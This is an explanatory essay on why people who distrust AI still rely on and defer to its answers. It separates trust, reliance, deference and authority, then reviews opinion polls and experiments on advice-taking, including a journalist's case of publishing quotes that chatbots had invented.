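# Why people who distrust AI still defer to its answers

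## Trust, reliance, deference and authority: what they mean and how they are measured

Many people tell pollsters that they do not trust artificial intelligence (AI), yet many people use it and act on its answers. Psychologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers all study this gap, but they use the word "trust" in different ways. AI here mostly means chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer typed questions using a large language model (a statistical model of text). Much of the experimental work, however, concerns other tools, such as programs that classify images or score loan applicants. Whether it is inconsistent to distrust AI and still use it depends on what a person distrusts and what they do with the answer.

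Peter Vandermeersch has described relying on language models despite having warned colleagues about them. He led the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and, according to Euronews (2026), ran the Irish arm of the publisher Mediahuis from 2022 to 2025. He then became a Mediahuis fellow and wrote a newsletter about journalism. *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (DutchNews, 2026) reports that an NRC investigation found fake quotes in 15 of his 53 pieces. In *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), Vandermeersch wrote that he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook and worked from the summaries. He had repeatedly warned colleagues that language models produce quotes so good that a writer wants to use them.

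Asking a chatbot for a summary is only use, since he could have read the summary and thrown it away. Reliance means acting on the output, which he did when he built articles on it. Deference is narrower, and means adopting a source's answer in place of one's own judgement, without assessing the reasons for it. He deferred when he let the summaries replace his own check of what people had said. In doing so he also attributed authority to the tools, since he treated a quote's presence in a summary as a reason to believe that someone had said it. A person can attribute authority without deferring, by counting the source's word as one reason among several.

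His trust is harder to determine. He distrusted language models in general and warned about them, yet he writes that he was "trusting they were accurate" in the case of his own summaries. Once he noticed the errors, he became less enthusiastic about AI and used it less. He still uses it for translations, working through documents and trying out headlines, but trusts it less than before. This is one man's account, written after his old newspaper had caught him, so it is weak evidence about his state of mind at the time.

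### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Psychologists most often quote a definition of trust from research on organisations. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman wrote in 1995 that trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do a particular thing. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, stresses that in their model the trusting party also has little means to monitor or control the other. For example, a manager who can check every line of an employee's work has little need to trust the employee. The model separates trust from trustworthiness, which consists of properties of the other party such as ability, benevolence and integrity.

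John Lee and Katrina See applied the idea to automated systems in 2004. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behavior, such as acting on the system's output. In their account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether an operator leaves a task to the machine.

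Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe the usual model as a chain. A person judges how trustworthy a system seems, that judgement produces an attitude of trust, and the attitude leads to trusting behaviour. The chain can break at each link. A sound system may look unsound, and an attitude may never turn into action. So trust and reliance can combine in four ways:

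| | High reliance | Low reliance |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | A shopper believes an online shop's notice that a product is out of stock, and looks elsewhere | A parent thinks self-driving cars drive well, but will not put a child in one |
| **Low trust** | A person rates an AI adviser below a human one, but revises a judgement just as far on its advice | A forecaster sees an algorithm make a mistake and goes back to working alone |

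The shop example comes from *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025), which uses it to show how ordinary it is to accept what a machine tells us. The parent's case shows the gap between attitude and behaviour, which Everett and colleagues connect with anxiety about new technology and high perceived risk. The forecaster shows what researchers call algorithm aversion. The remaining combination, low trust with high reliance, looks the oddest. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but updated their judgements to a similar degree on advice from either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also notes that a person may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly.

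Whether it is a mistake to trust, rely on or defer to a source, or to treat it as an authority, depends on how accurate the source is and what the person would have done without it. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a source and how accurate it is. Irlenbusch adds that some refusals have nothing to do with accuracy, since a person may turn down a good system because they think a human should make the decision.

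### The argument that nobody can trust a machine

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of "trust in AI". On their view, trust is a relation between persons that depends on the other party having good will or answering to a commitment, and a program does neither. They accept that people can rely on AI as they rely on a chair, which can fail them but can't betray them. Calling this reliance trust, they argue, only adds a misleading suggestion that the machine cares.

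Magnus reaches a similar conclusion by considering testimony. When we take a student's word that she comes from Vermont, we assume that she knows where she comes from and that she is sincere. Sincerity requires that what someone says could differ from what they believe, and a chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense. The argument has practical consequences in science. Koskinen (2023) observes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that most philosophers of science think collaborating researchers need to trust as well as rely on one another, and that only agents who can answer for their actions can enter relationships of trust. Opaque AI tools, which cannot answer for their actions, now do part of the work.

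Everett and colleagues reply that even if the conceptual point is correct, it doesn't change how people psychologically relate to machines. People apply social expectations to them. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI", but not to say the same of the moon or the number five. The psychological literature also divides trust into performance trust, the expectation that a system will get things right, and moral trust, the expectation that it is honest and follows ethical norms. This distinction matters for reading opinion polls, because someone who doubts a chatbot's honesty but expects it to convert a recipe correctly may tell a pollster "I don't trust AI" and then cook from its answer without contradicting themselves.

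One sense of trust fits objects. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it an unquestioning attitude, a disposition not to deliberate, like the one a climber has toward a rope during a climb. This is the kind of trust closest to deference. Magnus thinks nobody should take this attitude toward chatbots. But people can take it without a high opinion of the source, as long as they don't question it while using it, so even someone who would give a sceptical answer if asked can trust a chatbot in this way.

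### Can an AI system be an epistemic authority?

An epistemic authority is, roughly, a source much better placed than you to find the truth in some field. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued that you should treat what such a source says as preemptive, which means letting it replace your own weighing of the reasons instead of adding it as one more reason. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for this view, which rests on track records.

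As an invented example, suppose a source answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a layperson answers 70 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 34 questions, with the source right on 27 of these and the layperson right on 7. A layperson who always follows the source will score 90, while one who sides with their own view in a random half of the disagreements will score about 80. Laypeople who weigh their own reasons will therefore be less accurate than those who always defer, unless they can spot some of the 7 questions the source gets wrong and they get right.

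Lange thinks that users sometimes can, and that preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts. A system's impressive record may lead users to assume that it has already taken into account whatever they know. The system also shows few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people notice when a human expert is out of their depth. A doctor who drops their own reasoning for an unexplained verdict is left with no reasoning. Lange proposes instead that users treat the output as one reason to weigh with the rest of the evidence. In practice, the user still defers by default, except in four situations: the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. Vandermeersch knew before he started writing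 that chatbots invent quotes, so the exception for recurring errors already applied. The rule did not help him because he did not apply it while working.

Scholars disagree about whether AI can hold this kind of authority. On the standard account, an authority has superior knowledge and passes it on by testimony, and both seem to require beliefs and intentions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) describes Rico Hauswald's 2025 proposal to change this account. Hauswald observes that people already defer to things that hold no beliefs, so he defines an authority as anything that provides indicators of truth strong enough that a person should adopt the belief they support. A sufficiently reliable chatbot meets this definition. Bell objects that a tree's rings also meet it, as an authority on the tree's age, and that Hauswald has reduced authority to mere reliability.

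Mizrahi (2025) makes two further arguments against the proposal in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. The first is that language models produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning speech without any concern for truth. The second is that they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Hauswald replied in the same journal, the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is fair, since people are right to believe a thermometer's reading even though a thermometer has no concern for truth either.

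Magnus would say that the comparison is too generous to chatbots, because a thermometer responds directly to temperature, while a chatbot has only a model of how people talk. That premise is still relevant, but it has weakened since he wrote, because many chatbots now search the web or run calculations before they answer. Perplexity, one of the tools Vandermeersch used, is a search tool.

The argument from responsibility is harder to answer because it applies however accurate the AI is. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, take a middle position. They deny that AI can have genuine expertise but, according to a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine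 in Zurich, allow it a weak authority in certain contexts.

People can grant authority to a source that does not deserve it, so whether they treat AI as an authority is an empirical question. In a user study, Milella and Cabitza (2026, *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*) found that trust in automation was a primary factor in how people attribute authority to AI. Trusting AI and seeing it as an authority are therefore distinct but related attitudes, and evidence about one bears on the other.

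### Measuring trust and advice-taking

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, either with a single question, such as "Do you trust ChatGPT?", or with a questionnaire of many items. Everett and colleagues point out that these questionnaires often mix questions about trust with questions about the system's qualities, such as whether ChatGPT is reliable. A high score may then mean that the respondent would depend on the system, or only that they think it works. Some economists have instead used the trust game, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. The game is an odd way to measure trust in an AI, since a program is unlikely to value money as a person does.

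To measure reliance, experimenters need to know what a person would have answered alone. Most use the judge-advisor system, in which the participant answers a question, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of sequence. Twenty of the 22 also tested novices, so most of the measurements come from people without special knowledge of the task.

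For questions with a fixed set of answers, a common measure of reliance is the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the advised answer. Suppose a participant answers 100 questions, disagrees with the AI on 40 of them at first, and switches to its answer on 24 of those. The switch rate is 24/40, or 0.6. The participant's final answers match the AI's on 84 questions, but the participant had already chosen 60 of those answers before seeing any advice. This is why Raees and Papangelis consider agreement alone a poor measure of reliance.

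The switch rate does not distinguish good switches from bad ones. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to know the right answers. Suppose the AI was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements and wrong in 10, and the participant switched in 20 of the 30 and in 4 of the 10. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers the participant switched to, 4/10 or 0.4. Under-reliance is the share of right AI answers the participant did not switch to, 10/30 or about 0.33. The same person relies on the AI both too much and too little within one session, which a single average would hide.

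For numerical estimates researchers use the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, the AI's figure is 200, and the participant settles on 160. The weight is (160 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.6, so the participant moved 60 per cent of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means that the advice had no effect, 0.5 means that the person settled halfway between the two figures, and 1 means that the person adopted the advice. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, and when the two are close, a small change in the final answer can shift the weight a lot. With a first guess of 100, advice of 102 and a final answer of 104, the weight is 2, although the answer changed by only 4 sweets. The weight also does not depend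 on the true number. It is 0.6 whether the jar holds 200 sweets, in which case the participant should have moved further, or 100, in which case the participant should not have moved at all.

None of these numbers measures deference. A weight of 1 can come from someone who accepted the answer without checking it, or from someone who studied the AI's reasoning and found it better than their own. Counts of use are even worse measures. A person may open a chatbot every day to translate letters, to collect ideas they mostly reject, or because an employer requires it, and may still check every answer that matters. Irlenbusch similarly argues that nobody can infer calibration from use or acceptance alone. To measure deference, an experimenter has to observe whether participants check the answers, for example by planting errors that they have the knowledge and time to catch and counting how many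 they let through. Measuring authority attribution requires a different design, in which two groups receive identical advice but only one group sees it labelled with the name of an AI.

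## What surveys say about trust in AI and its use

Most of the evidence that people distrust AI comes from opinion polls, many of them American. Pollsters ask about AI in general and offer three or four answers. Some questions are about whether what AI tells people is accurate, some are about how the companies behind it behave, and some are about how it affects society. Any of these results can end up in a headline about trust, but opinion on the three subjects has moved in different directions since 2024.

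### What the questions are about

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* tracks how US adults have felt each year since 2021 about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". Respondents can say they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who felt more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in June 2026, when Pew polled 3,488 adults. The share who felt more excited fell from 18 to 9 per cent over the same years. Concern jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has hardly changed since. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may explain the jump.

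Concern is different from distrust, since a person may worry about AI because it works. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 70 per cent of the 1,397 adults surveyed in March 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. AI would be unlikely to do that if employers found its work useless.

Other survey questions measure trust in companies. In a February 2026 Pew poll of 5,119 adults, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 per cent trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Someone can think a company is reckless and still believe its chatbot is accurate.

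The survey questions most relevant to reliance on AI's answers are about trust in the information it gives. In a Quinnipiac telephone poll, 3 per cent of respondents said they thought they could "trust the information generated by AI" "almost all of the time", 18 per cent said "most of the time", 49 per cent "only some of the time" and 27 per cent "hardly ever".

*State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, comes close to measuring authority attribution. In July and August, the pollsters asked 1,036 adults how likely they would be to consider information factual if a given source had verified it. Nine per cent were very or extremely likely to do so if the source was "an AI bot or agent", against 49 per cent for scientists and 17 per cent for the media.

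People are just as reluctant to let AI decide things about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who should get a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure should come first. More would accept it as an assistant, including 34 per cent for hiring. But these answers are predictions about one's own conduct or preferences about how institutions should behave, and people can act differently, as they did in the preprint on AI moral advisers.

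Results also depend on the answers a pollster offers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples and found that many people take a middle answer when they can. When Gallup polled 3,270 adults in May 2026, 52 per cent chose the answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and only 9 per cent said it does more good than harm. Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life had no middle option, and 34 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. In all five surveys, however, negative views outnumbered positive ones.

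### Is trust falling?

Recent headlines suggest that it is. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, covers Pew's October wave of 5,273 adults. More of them worried that AI is moving too fast, and negative views of its future impact on the environment and on schools had risen sharply. Neither finding concerns the accuracy of AI's answers. Grouped by subject, the main changes are these:

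| Subject | Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | AP-NORC | Not very or not at all confident that AI information is reliable and factual | 64% (2024) | 49% (August 2026) |
| Accuracy | Quinnipiac University Poll | Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time | 22% (April 2025) | 21% (March 2026) |
| Companies | Gottfried and colleagues | Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
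| Companies | Gallup | Trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (May 2026) |
| Public interest | Rutgers | Confident in AI to act in the public interest | About 46% (late 2024) | 46% (July 2026) |
| Society | AP-NORC | AI will do more to hurt society | 44% (2025) | 52% (August 2026) |
| Society | Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| Daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |

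Trust in what AI tells people has not fallen on either measure, and on one of them it has risen a good deal. The 15-point drop in AP-NORC's doubters is far larger than sampling error could produce, since the margin in the latest poll is 4.1 points. In the same poll, the share who trust chatbots "not at all" for information about the government also fell, from 61 to 41 per cent. In its press release, AP-NORC (2026) wrote only that confidence had "improved somewhat". Most of the movement was into "somewhat confident", which rose from 30 to 41 per cent, and just 9 per cent are very or extremely confident in AI information.

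Quinnipiac's figures do not show the same improvement. This may be because its comparison starts in April 2025 and misses an improvement that came after AP-NORC's 2024 poll. The answer scales also differ, so someone who has gone from "not very confident" to "somewhat confident" may still tell Quinnipiac that they can trust AI "only some of the time". But a shift like that should also have shrunk the "hardly ever" group, which went from 24 to 27 per cent, a change within the margin of error. Trust in AI's information therefore seems to have risen or held steady, depending on the period and the question.

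The main evidence for falling trust, in the usual sense of the word, is Gallup's drop from 31 to 27 per cent. That figure concerns trust in businesses that use AI, and it is still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Gallup also found that between 2023 and 2026 the share of people who thought AI was worse than humans fell by seven points for driving a car and by six for giving financial advice. So Americans came to think better of AI's abilities while staying wary of the firms that use it.

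Attitudes have worsened most clearly in what people expect AI to do to society and to their own lives, where three pollsters found that pessimism rose by 8 to 11 points in about a year. Even so, opinion can change direction quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favourable views of AI rose from 42 to 46 per cent between September and early October, while unfavourable views fell from 51 to 45 per cent.

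Steady averages can also hide large shifts in opposite directions. In the Rutgers poll, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while among Republicans it rose from 45 to 56. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar split over companies, with lack of confidence rising from 59 to 65 per cent among Democrats and falling from 60 to 53 among Republicans. Since supporters of both parties had access to the same chatbots, their answers probably reflect politics as well as any experience of the tools. There is no reason to expect that a Democrat who lost confidence in AI's public role also stopped trusting it for everyday answers such as recipes.

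### How many people distrust AI and use it anyway

Quinnipiac's interviewers also read out a list of activities and asked whether people had used AI tools for them. Fifty-one per cent had used AI to research topics they were curious about, up from 37 per cent in April 2025. In the same poll, 76 per cent thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever. Those two figures are enough to work out a minimum for the overlap. Only 24 per cent of adults fall outside the low-trust group. If every one of them had used AI for research, they would make up 24 of the 51 points, and the other 27 would have to come from people with low trust:

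51 + 76 − 100 = 27

So at least 27 per cent of adults have researched something with AI and think they can trust its information only some of the time at best. They make up at least 53 per cent of those who have used it for research. The two survey totals used to calculate the 27 per cent minimum each have a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the minimum could be as low as about 20 per cent. The true share could also be much larger, because the totals allow for low trust among all 51 per cent who have used AI for research.

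Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, commented that the "contradiction between use and trust of AI is striking". A year earlier, when the trust figures were almost the same, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill had called them "reassuring" in the release for Quinnipiac University Poll (2025). O'Neill's reading fits the question better. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to explain the plot of a film but asks a pharmacist how much of a medicine to take. Her conduct is consistent with saying that she trusts AI only some of the time. She would be inconsistent if she acted on an answer she expected to be wrong when the error would hurt her. The poll could not detect that kind of inconsistency, because it did not cover which answers people acted on or whether they checked them.

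The calculation also does not show that any of the people who "hardly ever" trust AI use it. They make up 27 per cent of adults, and 27 per cent of adults also volunteered that they had never used AI tools. These could in principle be the same people, in which case everyone in the minimum overlap would have said they trust AI "only some of the time". And someone who has used AI for research may have tried it only once, and perhaps been put off.

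The totals depend heavily on how a survey defines use. Rutgers found that 72 per cent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent use chatbots and 24 per cent use them daily. The first figure was 33 per cent in 2024, though that question was slightly different. Rutgers also recruited online without a random sample, which may have brought in more people who are comfortable with technology. Roser left polls of this kind out of his comparison. He mentions one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew later found 3 per cent using a random panel.

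People also use other sources that they say they distrust. In AP-NORC's poll, 42 per cent of adults get information about the government from social media every day, and 64 per cent trust that information only a little or not at all, so at least 6 per cent do both. For chatbots, the figures are 11 and 71 per cent, so everyone who gets information about the government from them daily could trust it at least moderately.

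### Trust among users and non-users

To find out whether the people who distrust AI are the people who use it, a pollster has to compare the two answers person by person. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) does this for 1,090 adults whom it polled in November 2025. The question was "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?", and exactly half of adults had "some" or "a lot" of trust. The average conceals a steep gradient:

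| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust | Not much trust | No trust at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 25% | 1% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 35% | 12% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 37% | 43% |

About 60 per cent of adults with little or no trust in AI's information never use AI in their personal lives, though some of them may use it at work. Among those with no trust at all, the share who never use it privately is about four in five. Multiplying each group's size by its rate of personal use shows that roughly 20 per cent of all adults have little or no trust in AI's information but use it at least occasionally, and more than half of these use it only occasionally. Fewer than 4 per cent of adults use AI and have no trust in its information at all, so people who use it every day without any trust in it are rare.

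This seems to conflict with the best-known figure on the subject. Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reports that two in three American users say they don't trust AI tools but use them anyway, while NORC found that only about a third of users have little or no trust. The wording probably accounts for much of the gap. NORC asked about information and let people choose "some trust", while the Ipsos result concerns "AI tools", a phrase that also covers what a company does with a user's data. In a separate question, Ipsos found that most people familiar with AI trust it to be accurate, and that trust drops mainly over privacy. Ipsos gives neither a sample size nor dates for the poll, so its two-thirds figure deserves less weight than NORC's.

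Daily users of AI may be four times as likely as non-users to trust what it tells them, yet about as worried as adults overall about where the technology is heading. Rutgers found that 48 per cent of daily users are worried about AI, compared with 50 per cent of all adults, so a survey that asked only about worry would miss the link between use and trust.

NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, as familiarity builds confidence. The figures from its single poll fit that idea, but they would look the same if people who already trusted AI were more likely to start using it. National trends do not settle the matter either. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who had never used AI fell from 33 to 27 per cent in a year, while trust stayed flat. But even if those six points of newcomers had all moved from the trust level of NORC's non-users (20 per cent) to that of its occasional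 users (56 per cent), average trust would have risen by only about two points, too little for a poll of this size to detect.

If using AI does build trust in it, better understanding need not be the reason. Rutgers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49 per cent right and the whole sample 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. Yet 82 per cent of daily users said they understand the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 per cent of all adults. Better knowledge of the kind Rutgers tested therefore cannot explain daily users' greater trust, but that trust could still be justified, because people can learn from experience which answers are reliable without knowing how the system works.

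### Age and country

Young adults use AI more than older adults do and, on several questions, view it more negatively. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57 per cent of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28 per cent of older adults. They also found that 48 per cent of those under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's poll, the share of under-30s who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year, and the share who do not trust them at all to do so rose from 29 to 41 per cent.

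Young people trust information from AI more than older people do. Quinnipiac found that 26 per cent of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 on) think they can trust it most or almost all of the time, compared with 25 per cent of millennials, 21 per cent of Generation X, 15 per cent of baby boomers and 6 per cent of people born before 1946. It is therefore fairly common for a young person to dislike AI companies and still believe their chatbots.

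In NORC's survey, trust was lowest among people aged 30 to 44, at 42 per cent, compared with 55 per cent among both those aged 18 to 29 and those aged 45 to 59. NORC suggests that millennials became informed sceptics after seeing technology bubbles burst. But in Quinnipiac's poll, millennials, who are nearly the same age group, were among the most trusting. NORC had 1,090 respondents across four age groups, so chance may explain part of the dip.

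Outside the United States, the broadest evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, which began in November 2024. According to a summary in The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, 66 per cent use AI regularly and 46 per cent are willing to trust it. At least 20 per cent of respondents therefore use AI regularly without being willing to trust it (66 − 46). This result is stronger than Quinnipiac's in that it measures regular use rather than a single attempt. But it measures willingness to trust AI systems in general, which may cover more than the accuracy of their answers.

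An average over 47 countries can mislead, as an average over users and non-users can, because it combines countries with many trusting users and countries with many distrustful non-users. Gillespie and colleagues found that people in advanced economies report less AI training and lower AI literacy than people in emerging economies. In Quinnipiac's poll, Americans who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI were about twice as likely to trust its information most of the time as those who said they knew hardly anything. If that link holds elsewhere, American polls will understate how much people in emerging economies trust what AI tells them.

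## How well a person's stated trust predicts reliance

In NORC's survey, people who trusted AI's information more also used AI more, but pollsters cannot observe whether people act on a chatbot's answers. In experiments, researchers ask participants how much they trust an AI system, count how often they follow its advice, and calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation (r) of 1 means the two measures rise together along a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls as the other rises. When researchers compare individuals, r is usually much lower than the value close to 1 they would find if trust alone decided reliance.

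### Comparing one person with another

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated trust in automated systems with dependence on them, the field's usual term for reliance. They found that the average correlation across people was "quite low", and concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes the correlation as generally positive but widely varying in strength, since workload, risk and the machine's performance also affect whether people use it. Much of this literature is about older kinds of automation, such as warning systems and military equipment, so experiments with language models are a useful check.

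Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, a language model gave a true-or-false verdict and a percentage certainty. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict, then chose to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants rated their trust in the system afterwards, and those who trusted it more had accepted more of its verdicts (r = 0.425). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a co-author's doctoral thesis, reprints the study, so the two publications count as one result.

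Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation between trust and acceptance when the three groups are pooled, but a negative one within each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), which would mean that the more trusting people followed the AI less. Pooling can reverse the sign of a correlation only if the groups differ a good deal, and these hardly did. They accepted 52, 58 and 54 per cent of the verdicts, and the type of explanation had no detectable effect on trust. The pooled correlation should therefore be close to the average of the three, which is −0.29. Warren and colleagues report exactly that correlation between trust and use of the documents, so the negative figures may belong to that result and have been misplaced. The positive figure is more believable because it fits the paper's other analyses, but it deserves some caution until they explain the discrepancy.

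A study of health advice produced a similar figure. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire and tested it on 385 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting. They then read advice from OpenAI's o3 model, chose again, and rated statements about trust, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and about distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks".

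Among the 146 participants who had at first disagreed with the AI, reliance had a correlation of 0.35 with trust and −0.19 with distrust. The preprint of the same study, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), gives 0.37 and −0.19. Distrust was therefore a poor predictor of whether people would reject the advice. The participants also filled in two older questionnaires, one about the system in general and one about their tendency to trust technology.

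| Study | What people rated | What counted as reliance | r | Share of variation (r²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Trust in the system | Accepting its verdicts on eight claims | 0.425 | 18% |
| Kopka and colleagues | Trust in this piece of advice | Switching to it | 0.35 | 12% |
| Kopka and colleagues | Distrust of this piece of advice | Switching to it | −0.19 | 4% |
| Kopka and colleagues | Trust in the system in general | Switching to its advice | 0.24 | 6% |
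| Kopka and colleagues | Tendency to trust technology | Switching to the advice | 0.07 | Under 1% |

### What a correlation of 0.425 means

Squaring the correlation of 0.425 gives the share of the variation in how often people accepted the AI's verdicts that differences in trust account for, which is about 18 per cent. The other 82 per cent comes from chance and from other differences between participants, such as what they already knew about the claims and how carefully they read the documents.

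Even with this correlation between trust and reliance, many people can trust AI little but rely on it a lot. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 36 of every 100 people with below-median trust rely on the AI more than the median person does. With no correlation, the number would be 50.

A correlation also gives a rate at which changes in trust would translate into changes in reliance, if the link were entirely causal. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically are from the average:

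change in reliance = r × change in trust (both in standard deviations)

If a person's trust fell by one standard deviation, their reliance would fall by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Someone who started in the middle of the group on both measures would then trust the AI less than 84 per cent of the original group did, but would still rely on it more than about a third of them did.

A fall in trust of one standard deviation is large by the standards of opinion polls. Gallup found that trust in businesses fell from 31 to 27 per cent, a shift of about 0.12 standard deviations if trust follows a bell curve with a fixed cut-off between trusting and not trusting. A shift of one standard deviation would have left only 7 per cent trusting. If reliance falls by 0.425 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust, the drop Gallup found would lower reliance by about 0.05 standard deviations,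 moving the middle person only from the 50th to the 48th percentile. Even this is probably an overestimate, because Gallup asked about companies and not about the accuracy of answers.

The link between stated trust and reliance may not be entirely causal, either. Both Warren and colleagues and Kopka and colleagues measured trust after the decisions, so some people may have reported high trust because they had just followed the advice and wanted to think well of it. People may also have accepted verdicts because they had checked them, not out of deference. Checking evidently explains much of the reliance in the fact-checking experiment, where 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and participants accepted 73 per cent of the correct verdicts but only 36 per cent of the wrong ones.

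On the other hand, imprecise measurement makes a correlation look weaker than the true link. Eight decisions are a small sample of anyone's behaviour, and Kopka and colleagues had just one decision per person. Statisticians correct for this with the reliability of each measure, which is the share of its variation that is not noise:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of reliance measure)

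Suppose the trust ratings had a reliability of 0.9 and the eight decisions a reliability of 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.425 would then reflect a true correlation of about 0.58, and trust would account for about a third of the variation in reliance. Stated trust may therefore be more closely related to reliance than the observed correlation shows, though other factors would still account for most of the variation.

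### Why averages give much higher correlations

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and switching. In their study, 60 laypeople answered science questions and 20 doctors made diagnoses, with 30 problems per person. Each problem followed the judge-advisor sequence, with a simulated AI that also stated its confidence. After giving a final answer, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers used each rating to predict what the person would do on the next problem.

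The high correlations result from how they were calculated. The calculation pooled all the cases, across participants, in which someone had disagreed with the AI, and grouped them by the person's latest trust rating. It then correlated the ratings with their switch rates, giving more weight to ratings with more cases. It therefore compares at most eleven averages, one for each point on the trust scale, rather than individual people or decisions.

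Averaging decisions at each trust level can make trust look like a much better predictor of individual reliance than it is. Suppose people disagree with an AI 300 times, 100 each at low, medium and high trust, and switch to its answer 40, 50 and 60 times respectively. The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. Across all 300 decisions, the correlation is only 0.16, because people switched in 40 of the low-trust cases and kept their own answer in 40 of the high-trust ones. Individuals are hard to predict because people who give the same trust rating act differently, and averaging removes those differences.

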